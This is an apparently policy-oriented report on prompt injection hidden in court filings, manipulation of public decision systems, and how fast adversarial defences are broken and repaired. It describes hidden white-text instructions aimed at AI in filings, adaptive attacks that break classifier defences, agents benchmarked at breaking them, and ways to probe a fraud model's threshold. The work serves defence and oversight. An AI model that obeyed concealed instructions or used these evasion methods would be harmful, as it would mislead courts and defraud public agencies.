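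A person at the court noticed that the filings had more white space than Elliott's others, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text in another filing, and on the morning of the hearing he submitted yet another, with a greeting he hoped nobody could see and a link to a cartoon video.

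Elliott said he was auditing the court. Some of its orders contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anybody had read his filings. He said the later messages were jokes. In an email to 404 Media, he argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI system would encounter it and confirm that the court used AI.

The first half of this argument was wrong because a person did find the text. The second half leaves out the dangerous possibility that an AI system obeys the instruction and nobody notices. An honest audit could have used a harmless phrase that didn't ask for a favourable answer.

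Spader did not believe the explanation. Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* quotes his ruling of 6 August at length. Spader compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge, which is improper because the other side can't see it or reply. Connecticut's recently adopted court rule on AI dealt with checking AI output for problems such as invented citations, but did not cover a litigant who tampers with what AI reads. Spader therefore relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings, and cited a Brazilian prompt injection ruling in support.

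He let the lawsuit continue but required Elliott to file on paper. Elliott objected that the court scans paper documents, so faint grey text might still get through. Elliott is right that paper is not a complete defence, but printing does remove white text on a white page.

The attempt had no effect on any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader did use AI when writing his decision, to translate the Brazilian ruling and check his legal authorities.

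404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one test of one model with a clumsy instruction, and a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of what influenced it.

### Attempts that nobody noticed

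The courts' own software or technology staff found most of these attempts, an opponent found the one in Ibirité, and an observant person found the one in Connecticut. In each case, something odd in the document seems to have led to the discovery. No report describes anyone noticing a strange ruling first and tracing it back to hidden text.

The known cases are a biased sample because they come from courts that check for hidden text, or from filings where someone had a reason to look closely. Many were also crude, with instructions that openly addressed an AI, and one filing repeated its message on every page. Attackers who took more care are probably underrepresented.

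The number of cases found is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attempts. The Superior Court of Justice's 40 filings imply a total of about 44 if its checks catch nine out of ten hidden commands, but 400 if they catch one in ten. The São Paulo petition shows that old cases can surface later, and Sagin notes that a national database holds 3.6 billion court documents as searchable text. Searching it for phrases addressed to AI would be an easy way to find more cases, although this would miss text that reads like ordinary argument.

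None of these cases includes evidence that a hidden instruction changed a decision. In Parauapebas there was no defence to weaken, in Connecticut no AI read the filings, and at the Supreme Court Zanin said he didn't use AI for his analysis. But such evidence would be hard to get, because a court would have to show that a model had read the text, that its summary changed as a result, and that the judge relied on the altered part.

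A court could test the first two steps by running the same version of the model on the document several times with the hidden text and several times without it. This requires records of which model and instructions the court used at the time. In its guidance *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) asks courts to keep such records so that they can rerun suspicious cases under controlled conditions. The third step is harder to test, because a judge may not remember which sentence in a summary was persuasive.

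The CONPEDI paper argues that undetected injections are the more serious problem, and that a successful one proves by itself that the court accepted the machine's output uncritically and broke the Council's rule on human supervision. Undetected injections do seem more serious, but their success is weaker proof than the paper claims. A conscientious judge could check every sentence in a summary against the petition and still not notice that the summary left out the defendant's best argument.

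Spader wrote that prompt injection is "now everywhere" and that any incoming document can carry it. Officials who use a language model to read tenders, grant applications, patent applications or CVs are as exposed as courts are. They may also have less help finding an attack. The bank's lawyers in Ibirité had a strong reason to examine the appeal closely, but a company bidding for a contract doesn't normally see its rivals' tenders before the decision, and job applicants don't see one another's CVs.

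### Keeping hidden text away from the model

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to obey the document. The Minas Gerais centre offers judges a defensive prompt that does this, and Sagin recommends a similar one to lawyers. Such a prompt may stop clumsy attacks, but it is only more text in the same input as the document. Sagin warns that no current system is immune and that researchers keep finding ways around models' resistance.

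The Minas Gerais prompt also tells the model, if it finds an injection, to draft a section condemning the party responsible and setting the highest possible fine, although the same guidance says judges must not let AI weigh facts or decide the merits of a case. If the model raised a false alarm, it would draft a punishment for an innocent party, and a busy judge might sign it.

CNJ's guidance, which the Council approved on 9 June, concentrates on screening documents before they reach the model. It treats every document in a case as untrusted data and recommends that a separate program extract the text and record each passage's size, colour, contrast, position and page. The program then gives the model the text that a person would normally see and withholds any that is tiny, the same colour as the page, outside the visible area or otherwise suspicious.

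CNJ wants courts to keep the suspicious text, because it may be evidence of misconduct. Courts should record where the passage was and why the program removed it, let a person review it, and note the discovery in the case file so that the parties know about it. The judge still decides any punishment. The Minas Gerais centre had suggested filters that simply strip out hidden text, which would protect the model equally well but might leave nothing to investigate.

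This separation should work well against white text, though it will presumably put some innocent passages, such as a pale watermark or small footnotes, in the suspicious group. It is much less effective against instructions that anyone can see. A visible sentence deep in a long appendix can reach the model even if no human reads that far. The legal distinction depends on concealment, and Spader said that Elliott was free to address the court's use of AI in plain, visible words, which a language model could still obey.

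### Limiting what comes out

CNJ also recommends restricting the form of the model's answers. A summary would contain only fixed fields, such as the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the important documents, the disputed points and anything uncertain. A classification tool would have to give its suggested category and confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives. A tool meant only for summaries should not produce phrases that sound like rulings, such as "I grant the request", and a filter can block them or send them to a person for review.

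These formats leave less room for an injected instruction to work unnoticed. If the São Paulo text had caused a summarising tool to grant free legal aid, the output would have had no field for that decision. The Ibirité instruction would be harder to stop because it was meant to produce a biased summary, which can still fill every field in the required format.

Each important statement should link to the document, page or passage that supports it, so that staff can check whether it comes from the visible text. These links make an invented fact easy to catch, but an omission is harder because there is no statement to check. An empty field for one side's arguments would at least look odd.

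In its guidance, CNJ calls output filtering necessary but not sufficient. Filters work well when a court can define in advance what must not appear, such as a password or confidential personal data. They work poorly against subtle changes of meaning, and CNJ acknowledges that a summary may look impartial even though a hidden instruction has distorted it.

Brazilian rules make human review compulsory, but the Council says it is effective only if reviewers can see the sources, the suspicious passages and the points where the model was uncertain, and have been trained to recognise manipulation. Otherwise, it warns, review may become a formality, especially in courts with a large caseload. Thorough review also conflicts with the reason for using the tool, because the surest way to discover that a summary omits something is to read the whole petition, which is the work the summary was supposed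 to save.

The guidance is a set of proposals that courts can introduce in stages. The first stage includes logs, human supervision and basic controls on output. The second adds separation of suspicious text, fixed answer formats and links to evidence, and the third adds regular adversarial testing. CNJ fears that demanding everything at once would strain budgets and encourage courts to comply only on paper. But a court that has completed only the first stage may still pass white text straight to its model.

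The Council also wants to use Sinapses, its national AI platform, to record which tools read outside documents and how well each is protected.

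## How much manipulation of public systems has been documented?

Courts, auditors and agencies have confirmed that people manipulate public systems, but in most of the confirmed cases outside the courts, the manipulator was trying to fool a person, not a model. Articles about AI and fraud often mix such cases with laboratory results and predictions. The table sorts each item into one class by strength of evidence.

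| Strength of evidence | What happened | What it fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by a court, auditor or agency | Somebody altered a contractor's accounts in a dispute with the US government | Nobody in the end, because an expert noticed |
| Confirmed | A chatbot contacted Social Security staff and redirected benefits | Customer service staff |
| Confirmed | Callers changed the bank details of Social Security beneficiaries | Telephone staff |
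| Confirmed | Travellers used passports with morphed photographs | Passport offices and face recognition software |
| Confirmed | Lawyers and litigants hid instructions in court filings | No ruling, as far as anyone has shown |
| Reported by investigators | Fraud networks sent benefit systems hundreds of scripted applications | Unclear |
| Shown only in a laboratory | Researchers optimised changes to loan, payment and company records, and poisoned training data | Models and formulas under test |
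| Merely feared | Criminals poison an agency's fraud model, copy it from refusal letters, or run thousands of claims with AI agents | Nothing known so far |

### Altered accounts and redirected benefits

In August 2026, the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between US agencies and their contractors, found that somebody had manipulated financial documents, possibly with AI. Venergy, a construction management company, wanted about $4.23 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which wanted about $1.84 million from Venergy for missing a deadline. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), the department alleged that somebody had used electronic white boxes to hide the lists of current and completed contracts in three years of the company's audited accounts.

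The board concluded that the department would otherwise have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million. It sanctioned Venergy by dismissing its $4.23 million claim, but let the rest of the dispute continue.

The falsification is confirmed, but the evidence that AI was used is thin. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who helped produce the documents was a proponent of the AI tool Grok and would have had access to the chief executive's Adobe Acrobat account. The chief executive didn't know whether the employee had changed anything, and the company had neither asked them nor investigated. Drawing a white box over a page requires only an ordinary PDF editor. The board's 2025 annual report had already called parties' use of AI ripe for abuse, according to Pub K Group's *Civilian Board of Contract Appeals Releases Its Annual Report*.

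AI played a clearer part in an older fraud against the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US pensions and disability benefits. Ennis (2023), then the agency's inspector general, told a Senate committee about an investigation that began in 2020. Fraudsters abroad had used a chatbot to impersonate beneficiaries, contact customer service staff and change the bank accounts that received the benefits. Organised rings of "money mules" in the United States then collected and moved the money. Ennis defined a chatbot as a program that simulates conversation. The one used in this fraud was presumably much cruder than today's language models, but it worked because it only had to handle a routine phone call.

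People could commit the same fraud without a chatbot. Until April 2025, staff on the agency's national phone line could change a beneficiary's bank details after asking the caller to confirm some personal information. The blog Social Security News quotes an audit that looked for a pattern that suggests fraud, in which staff changed the bank details, the benefit failed to arrive, and staff then changed the details again. The audit found 3,109 beneficiaries with this pattern in the last three months of 2023.

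That number covers suspicious cases, not proven frauds, and the auditors examined a random sample of 200 to estimate how much money had been misdirected. *News Posts*, a list from the SSA's Office of the Inspector General, dates the audit to September 2025. The audit's title gives its main finding, which is that beneficiaries had not always authorised the changes and that this led to diverted payments.

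Face morphing remains the best-confirmed example of people fooling a government's machine-learning system, because automated border gates accepted some passports with morphed photos. Courts have also confirmed dozens of attempts at prompt injection, but not that any of them affected a ruling.

### Scripted claims and general warnings

The evidence that fraud groups probe benefit systems is second-hand. Miller says that evasion "is already happening", based on her interviews with investigators about scripted applications, but she names no agency and gives no count. The interviews also don't show what the groups were probing. Trial and error works against a model's score, a fixed rule or a date-of-birth check, and any of these might have caused an application to fail.

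Her account is plausible and consistent with the roughly 100,000 fraudulent advance claims that DWP once received in 18 months. Those claims don't confirm it, because a group could also produce a large number by copying one successful claim 1,000 times, without testing anything.

Miller's other warnings are predictions. She writes that AI agents could soon complete whole applications, upload fabricated documents, answer verification emails and talk to a call centre. She says the technology for this already exists. She also expects fake documents with consistent hidden details, such as a photograph whose embedded coordinates match the place it supposedly shows. She thinks every check that relies on submitted documents is "about to become meaningless".

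The Venergy case suggests that Miller's prediction goes too far. The department's expert became suspicious because the accounts conflicted with information the department already had, so a forgery with perfect metadata would also have failed. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that detecting AI fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something "so obviously bad" that a person can see it, Washington Technology reports. Agencies can also detect it by comparing documents with independent records. Miller's prediction is more convincing where an agency has no such records, as with a self-employed person's cash income.

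The Identity Theft Resource Center's *AI and the Risks of Social Security Fraud* warns that scammers use AI to invent identities by combining real Social Security numbers with false names, addresses or birth dates, and that these identities can sometimes pass basic checks. This is a general warning rather than an account of a particular case, so it does not document manipulation of a public system.

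In the latest statement from the Social Security inspector general's office, in September 2026, chief strategy officer Chad Bungard said that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud", just as the government is looking to AI to fight it (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). His office sees a great deal of fraud, so his view deserves some weight, but his remark doesn't establish that criminals have fooled a model.

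### What the fraud totals count

Official fraud totals are far larger than anything in the confirmed cases, but they don't measure manipulation specifically. Miller reports that the US Treasury said machine learning had helped it prevent or recover more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024, compared with $652 million the previous year. The total covers both fraud and improper payments, which include honest mistakes such as paying the wrong amount. It also includes recovered money, which comes from payments that initially got through. Because the Treasury said only that machine learning "helped", it is unclear how much of the $4 billion would have been lost without the models.

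Even a perfect count of stopped fraud would not measure evasion. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 fraudulent claims in one year and stops 600. The next year, fraudsters get better at evading its model and send 3,000 claims, of which the agency stops 1,200. The agency can report that it stopped twice as many claims, but the share it stopped fell from 60% to 40% and the number it missed rose from 400 to 1,800.

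The government would need to know the total amount of fraud to calculate the share it catches, but it has only a very rough estimate. *Adapting to the changing face of fraud*, a web page by the contractor Conduent, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put annual losses at between $233 billion and $521 billion. The gap between the two figures is about 70 times Treasury's $4 billion. The estimate also covers all federal fraud, including fraud that no model examined.

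Some official totals have little visible support. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, made a $13 billion fraud claim in 2026. Wakeman (2026) found in *GSA's $13 billion fraud claim relies on cases predating task force* that the settlements the agency cited came to $117 million, less than 1% of the total.

Conviction counts are firmer, but they don't measure manipulation of models either. The spring half-yearly report from SSA OIG (2026) lists 221 convictions and more than $201 million in "monetary accomplishments". It doesn't separate people who fooled software from people who lied on a form.

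### Do real attackers need the mathematics?

The confirmed cases all involved simple methods, such as white boxes, phone calls, blended photographs and white text. This fits the argument of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, that academic research on attacks has drifted away from what attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people in industry and could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

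*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) makes the same argument about software that monitors a computer network for intruders. It argues that gradient attacks are impractical there because attackers can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and the features constrain one another. It concludes that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

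These reasons apply only partly to public bodies. Few outsiders can see a benefit agency's model, although anyone can look up the M-score formula for company accounts. Outsiders can still get responses from a benefits system, since every claim is in effect a query, but those responses are slow and unclear. Attacks on loan data overcame the constraints between features once the program recalculated the monthly instalment after each step.

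An attacker can also search for a weakness without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attack that uses the gradient to pick promising changes to a file and then tries many of them. In response to the objection that real attackers don't work this way, the paper suggests that they could pick changes at random and keep whichever works best. The gradient mainly reduces the number of attempts needed, which matters little to someone with a copy of the detector but a lot to a fraud group that needs a new identity for each attempt.

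AI agents that write and run code reduce the skill and time needed to build an optimised attack. Whether that makes optimisation worthwhile depends on how well cheap tricks already work. Let k be the cost of submitting a claim, p the share of ordinary fraudulent claims that get paid, q the share of optimised ones that do, and C the cost of developing the attack. A group that wants N paid claims saves money by optimising if

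N(k/p − k/q) > C.

In an invented example, each claim costs £50 to submit, and optimising raises the success rate from 10% to 40%, so the cost per paid claim falls by £375, from £500 to £125. If the attack costs £30,000 to develop, it saves the group money only if the group wants more than 80 paid claims. If an AI agent cuts the development cost to £1,500, that threshold falls to four.

But if half of all crude claims already get through, and optimising raises that share only to 60%, the attacker saves about £17 per paid claim. Even the £1,500 attack then needs 90 paid claims to break even. Agents therefore make optimisation most attractive against agencies that already block crude claims.

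The evidence so far suggests that attackers mostly use AI to do familiar things faster. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks, but stressed that they did not exploit new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). This evidence is indirect because the centre was describing break-ins, not attempts to fool a classifier. The 2023 argument still describes known attacks on public decision systems, but it is now a much worse guide to what attackers could do, because a lack of expertise no longer holds them back.

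### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP suffered a cyberattack shortly after that warning. The department took online services down after detecting suspicious activity on Thursday 26 November, and confirmed two days later that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). The department described it as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026).

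This was an intrusion, and nothing in the official statements suggests that anyone manipulated a decision model or its training data. The damage came from the loss of services, which the department had shut down to protect personal data. Benefit and pension payments continued. The department said there was "no evidence of customer data loss" so far, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

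The role of AI is uncertain here too. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that AI tools had been used, then said the government was "confirming" it. His office used only the first, more cautious wording that day. Martin notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and that the government had not named a suspect.

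The news aggregator Semblen reports in *UK DWP cyber-attack* that Universal Credit's online service returned on 2 December, while the services for pensions and personal independence payments, a disability benefit, stayed offline. The next day, the minister Lilian Greenwood said in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions had not estimated what the incident would cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

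According to a second UK parliamentary answer, dated 7 December, self-employed claimants had to bring their monthly earnings figures to a jobcentre or give them to a case manager by phone during the shutdown. They could report online again once the service returned.

An intrusion can still lead to manipulation later, because somebody who copied the advances model or its training data could practise fooling the model in private. The government has reported no sign of this, but Burnham had only just ordered an investigation into the cause, so the early statements are weak evidence that nobody has done so.

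### Why so few cases come to light

An intrusion sets off alarms, but a successful evasion produces an ordinary approval. The agency pays the claim and closes the file.

Most of the confirmed cases were discovered because somebody stood to lose money. A pensioner whose benefit failed to arrive would complain, which explains the auditors' pattern of two changes in bank details. Veterans Affairs hired an expert because it faced a claim for millions. A false claim for an advance made in an invented name has no individual victim to complain, because taxpayers in general bear the loss.

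Random checks can find fraudulent claims that a model missed, but they don't show whether the claimants manipulated it. Suppose an agency investigates a random sample of 1,000 approved claims and finds that ten were fraudulent. All ten are false negatives, but the model makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. A claimant who adjusted an application to get a low score can leave the same file as one who was lucky. If many people were adjusting their claims, scores might bunch just below the threshold for flagging a claim. The agency could check for this, but outsiders would need access to the scores.

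Agencies also have reasons not to look for manipulation or publish what they find. In a conference talk reported in Fraud Conference News' *The “F” Word*, Miller argued that officials are rarely held accountable for fraud losses and fear bad publicity if they uncover them, whereas people at a private company would probably lose their jobs over losses on the same scale. Publishing details of a successful evasion could also let other fraudsters copy it before the agency has repaired the model.

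## How fast are exploits found, and how long do agencies stay exposed?

An exploit that nobody notices keeps working until the agency happens to change its system. The damage depends on how quickly attackers find a weakness and how long the agency then takes to notice and close it. Researchers have measured the speed of attack fairly well, at least in laboratories, but they have very little evidence on how quickly agencies repair a model.

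### Defences that fell in batches

Image classifiers have the longest record of attack and defence. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken them several at a time.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered images, taken from seven papers of the previous year. They first used a standard attack not tailored to the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed. They then designed an attack against each detector. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

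One of the detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra category for altered images. Carlini and Wagner first altered images to fool the original, unprotected classifier without accounting for the detector, which caught 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack on the protected classifier, treating "altered" as one more answer to avoid. This attack succeeded every time, and the average change to an image was only about 10% larger.

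An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence it faces. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied adaptive attacks to nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences worked by spoiling the gradient, which an attacker uses to calculate how to change the input. For example, a program might clean up each picture before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient.

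But a cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the cleaning step simply returned its input. The resulting direction was slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the seventh failed in part. The other two defences both trained the model on adversarial examples. The stronger one still classified 47% of the attacked pictures correctly, consistent with its inventors' claims.

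Defences kept failing even after testing improved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose 13 recent defences that illustrated different ideas and got past all of them. Inventors had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack designed for an earlier one, without reworking it. The team's successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. The inventors of 12 of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

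Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Testing against a fixed set of old attacks can't prove this, however high the defence scores.

Researchers have also overestimated how well defences protect language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested defences against prompts that try to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The defences looked about three times as protective against fixed prompts as they were against an attacker allowed ten attempts. They still helped, and combining several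 layers worked best.

Repeated attempts matter for public bodies because a refused applicant can usually apply again. A defence that stops 90% of single attempts stops only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of attackers who get ten independent tries. Attackers who learn from each failure will succeed more often.

### What AI agents could break in 2025

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work by giving them 75 image-classifier defences to break. Two of the researchers who had reached the earlier conclusion helped to build the test.

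Of these, 24 were known defences rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 were real research code. To find them, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and narrowed the list to 211 that described varied defences and came with public code. The team could get the code running for only 46 of those papers, some of which had more than one version.

For each defence, the agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change each one. It had to return 1,000 altered images, and it succeeded if the classifier's accuracy on them fell below half its normal level. A conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, added newer models in July.

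| Agent | Published | Teaching examples broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

(The March paper is inconsistent about the 13%. Elsewhere it gives the number of real defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke as six and as nine, which would be 12% or 18%.)

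Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the teaching examples, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A government that measured the threat with the teaching examples would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

To attack each real defence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to get the defence's code into a usable form, obtain a gradient from it, take a single attacking step and then build a full attack. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Twenty defences therefore survived because the agent couldn't get their code into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

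Old, messy code is poor protection for an agency with an ageing model, because coding agents have improved a great deal.

The agents were cheap to run, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A human expert would cost far more for even an hour's work. A run through the whole set of defences apparently took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

The benchmark could overstate or understate how easily agents can break defences. Other researchers had already published successful attacks on some of the defences, so a model might have learned the answer, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a success in their test doesn't prove a defence is broken, since they may have run the defence with poor settings. A defence that survived may have done so only because the one agent tested couldn't program well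 enough to break it.

Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models. The benchmark's public list of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores on real defences rose from 13% to 30% over three successive Claude models, so the 37% from July 2025 is best treated as a minimum. The 2020 conclusion about automation is out of date, since *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have designed attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods.

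### The agency's answer sets the pace

An agent in one of these experiments has the defence's code and sees the result of each attempt immediately. A contractor, an insider or someone with a stolen copy of an agency's model would be in a similar position, and could probably find a weakness within hours or days. A fraud group with no copy has to wait for the agency to decide its claims before it learns whether an attempt worked.

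In the earlier toy example, a group needed five successive claims to find its limit to within £50 in a range of £1,500. If each decision takes three days, that search lasts 15 days. The group can go faster by submitting claims in batches, but it then needs more of them:

| Claims submitted at a time | Rounds | Total claims | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 3 |

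AI can fill in the forms faster, but it can't make the agency answer sooner. Miller expects AI to cut this kind of probing from weeks to hours, which could happen only where the agency decides within hours or the attacker has a good private copy of the model. Thirty similar claims on one day are also much easier to notice than five spread over two weeks, if someone is checking for them.

When an agency pays urgent claims on the same day, attackers also learn that day whether an attempt worked, so faster services need faster monitoring. Slowing payments is not a good defence, because the people who ask for urgent money usually need it.

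### Why repairing a model takes so long

No public body appears to publish how long it takes to detect manipulation of a model, retrain it, and approve and deploy the new version. The cases described earlier give only rough clues, and none involved retraining a model.

In São Paulo, a judge first questioned a petition's hidden instructions four to 16 months after the filing. DWP received fraudulent advance claims for 18 months before it tightened its controls. The US Social Security Administration let callers change a beneficiary's bank details by phone until April 2025, although investigators had begun looking into diverted benefits in 2020. Judging by these cases, it seems ordinary for an agency to stay exposed for several months, although they may be unusually slow because problems fixed within a week rarely make the news.

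Changing a classifier's weights to catch one kind of fraud also changes its decisions on other claims, so a programmer can't fix it by correcting one faulty line, as they could with many software bugs.

The toy model flags a claim when 1.2a + 0.5n + 0.4m − 2 is above 0, where a is 1 if the bank account changed recently and 0 if it didn't, n is the number of other claims at the address, and m is the amount claimed in thousands of pounds. Suppose a group discovers that a £1,500 claim with no recent change of bank account and two other claims at the address scores −0.4, so the model doesn't flag it.

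The agency could lower the threshold to −0.5 to catch the claim, but it would then flag anyone who has recently changed banks and asks for more than £750, even with no other claims at the address. The limit for that person used to be £2,000.

Alternatively, the agency could raise the weight on other claims from 0.5 to 0.75. The group's claim would then score 0.1 and be flagged, but the agency would also flag every claim from an address with three or more others, such as a hostel, however little the person asked for. The group could then move to an address with one other claim, where it would score −0.65 and get through again.

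Anyone can work out these side effects on paper when there are three fields, but an agency whose model uses dozens of fields and hundreds of decision trees has to retrain it and test the result on many cases to find out whom the change affects.

Retraining also needs correctly labelled examples of the new fraud, which investigators have to produce. Thirty confirmed cases may hardly change a model trained on hundreds of thousands of records. If the agency recorded the group's earlier claims as honest, retraining could make the model worse.

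Somebody then has to approve the new model. DWP checks its advances model for disparities between groups, and an agency that skipped such a check to save time might fix the security problem but introduce discrimination. If a contractor built the model, the agency may also have to negotiate the work and wait for the contractor to be available. Faster hardware will do little to shorten these steps.

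An agency can act more quickly outside the model. It could write a temporary rule that sends every claim that shares an address with two or more others to an official, whatever its score. This is much more like a software patch, because a programmer can write the rule in an afternoon, staff can read it, and the agency can withdraw it later. But the rule will delay some honest families, and the group may soon work it out.

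### What software repair can tell an agency

Better figures are available for software on how much faster flaws can be found than fixed. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partner companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of those flaws.

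According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, Anthropic had 37,966 findings after seven months, of which 217, or about 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the model generated the 37,966 candidates, so they are the wrong total for calculating the share of flaws fixed. Outside reviewers had looked at 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The ledger marked 5,087 flaws as disclosed, and the 217 fixes are about 4% of those. By the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or 12%. Projects had been adding fixes slowly, so the jump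 from 217 to 629 probably reflects a different way of counting or a late update, as well as new repairs.

Even at 12%, most of the disclosed flaws have no confirmed fix. Experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also regard repair as the bottleneck, partly because someone has to read each report. According to VulnCheck, the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. An agency that ran an automated attack on its own model would likewise have to separate feasible frauds from combinations that no real claimant could submit.

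The public figures also leave out much of the repair work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may find flaws in their own products and fix them quietly. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. There is no total to compare that with, but it suggests that repair can be much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the system.

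The comparison with public bodies is loose. The ledger counts flaws and fixes but doesn't show how many days each repair took. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, while an agency has staff and a budget. Software fixes also rarely require new fraud investigations to provide training data. The figures support the general point that making flaws easier to find doesn't make them easier to fix, but nobody can use them to estimate how long a benefits agency would take.

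### Adding up the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the first successful use of an exploit until a repair is working in the live system. It is a sum:

W = detection + diagnosis + retraining + approval + deployment.

If attackers get r bad claims paid each day and each costs v, the loss is r × v × W. In a hypothetical case, a group gets 100 bad claims a day past a model and each pays $400, so the agency loses $40,000 a day. The agency takes 45 days to notice. Repair then takes 60 days: 10 for diagnosis, 15 for retraining, 25 for approval and 10 for deployment.

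| Time to detect | Time to repair | Exposure window | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 60 days, with a retrained model | 105 days | $4.2 million |
| Half a day | 60 days, with a retrained model | 60.5 days | $2.42 million |
| 45 days | 5 days, with a stopgap rule | 50 days | $2.0 million |
| Half a day | 5 days, with a stopgap rule | 5.5 days | $0.22 million |

Fast detection alone saves $1.78 million, and a stopgap alone saves $2.2 million. An agency that uses both avoids about 95% of the loss. If better computers cut retraining from 15 days to one and nothing else changed, the agency would still lose $3.64 million.

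The figure in the last row holds only if the stopgap stops every bad claim. If it stops only 80%, the group gets 20 claims a day paid for the 55 days until the retrained model arrives. That adds $0.44 million and brings the total to $0.66 million, which is still far below the cost of waiting.

Half a day is an optimistic estimate for detection. Suppose the agency receives 4,000 claims a day, including the 100 bad ones, and investigates a random 1% of them. In half a day it will check about 20 claims and have roughly a 40% chance of picking at least one of the group's. One fraudulent claim is also weak evidence of an exploit, because every benefits agency pays some fraudulent claims. Finding five similar ones would take about five days, plus the time needed to investigate each one.

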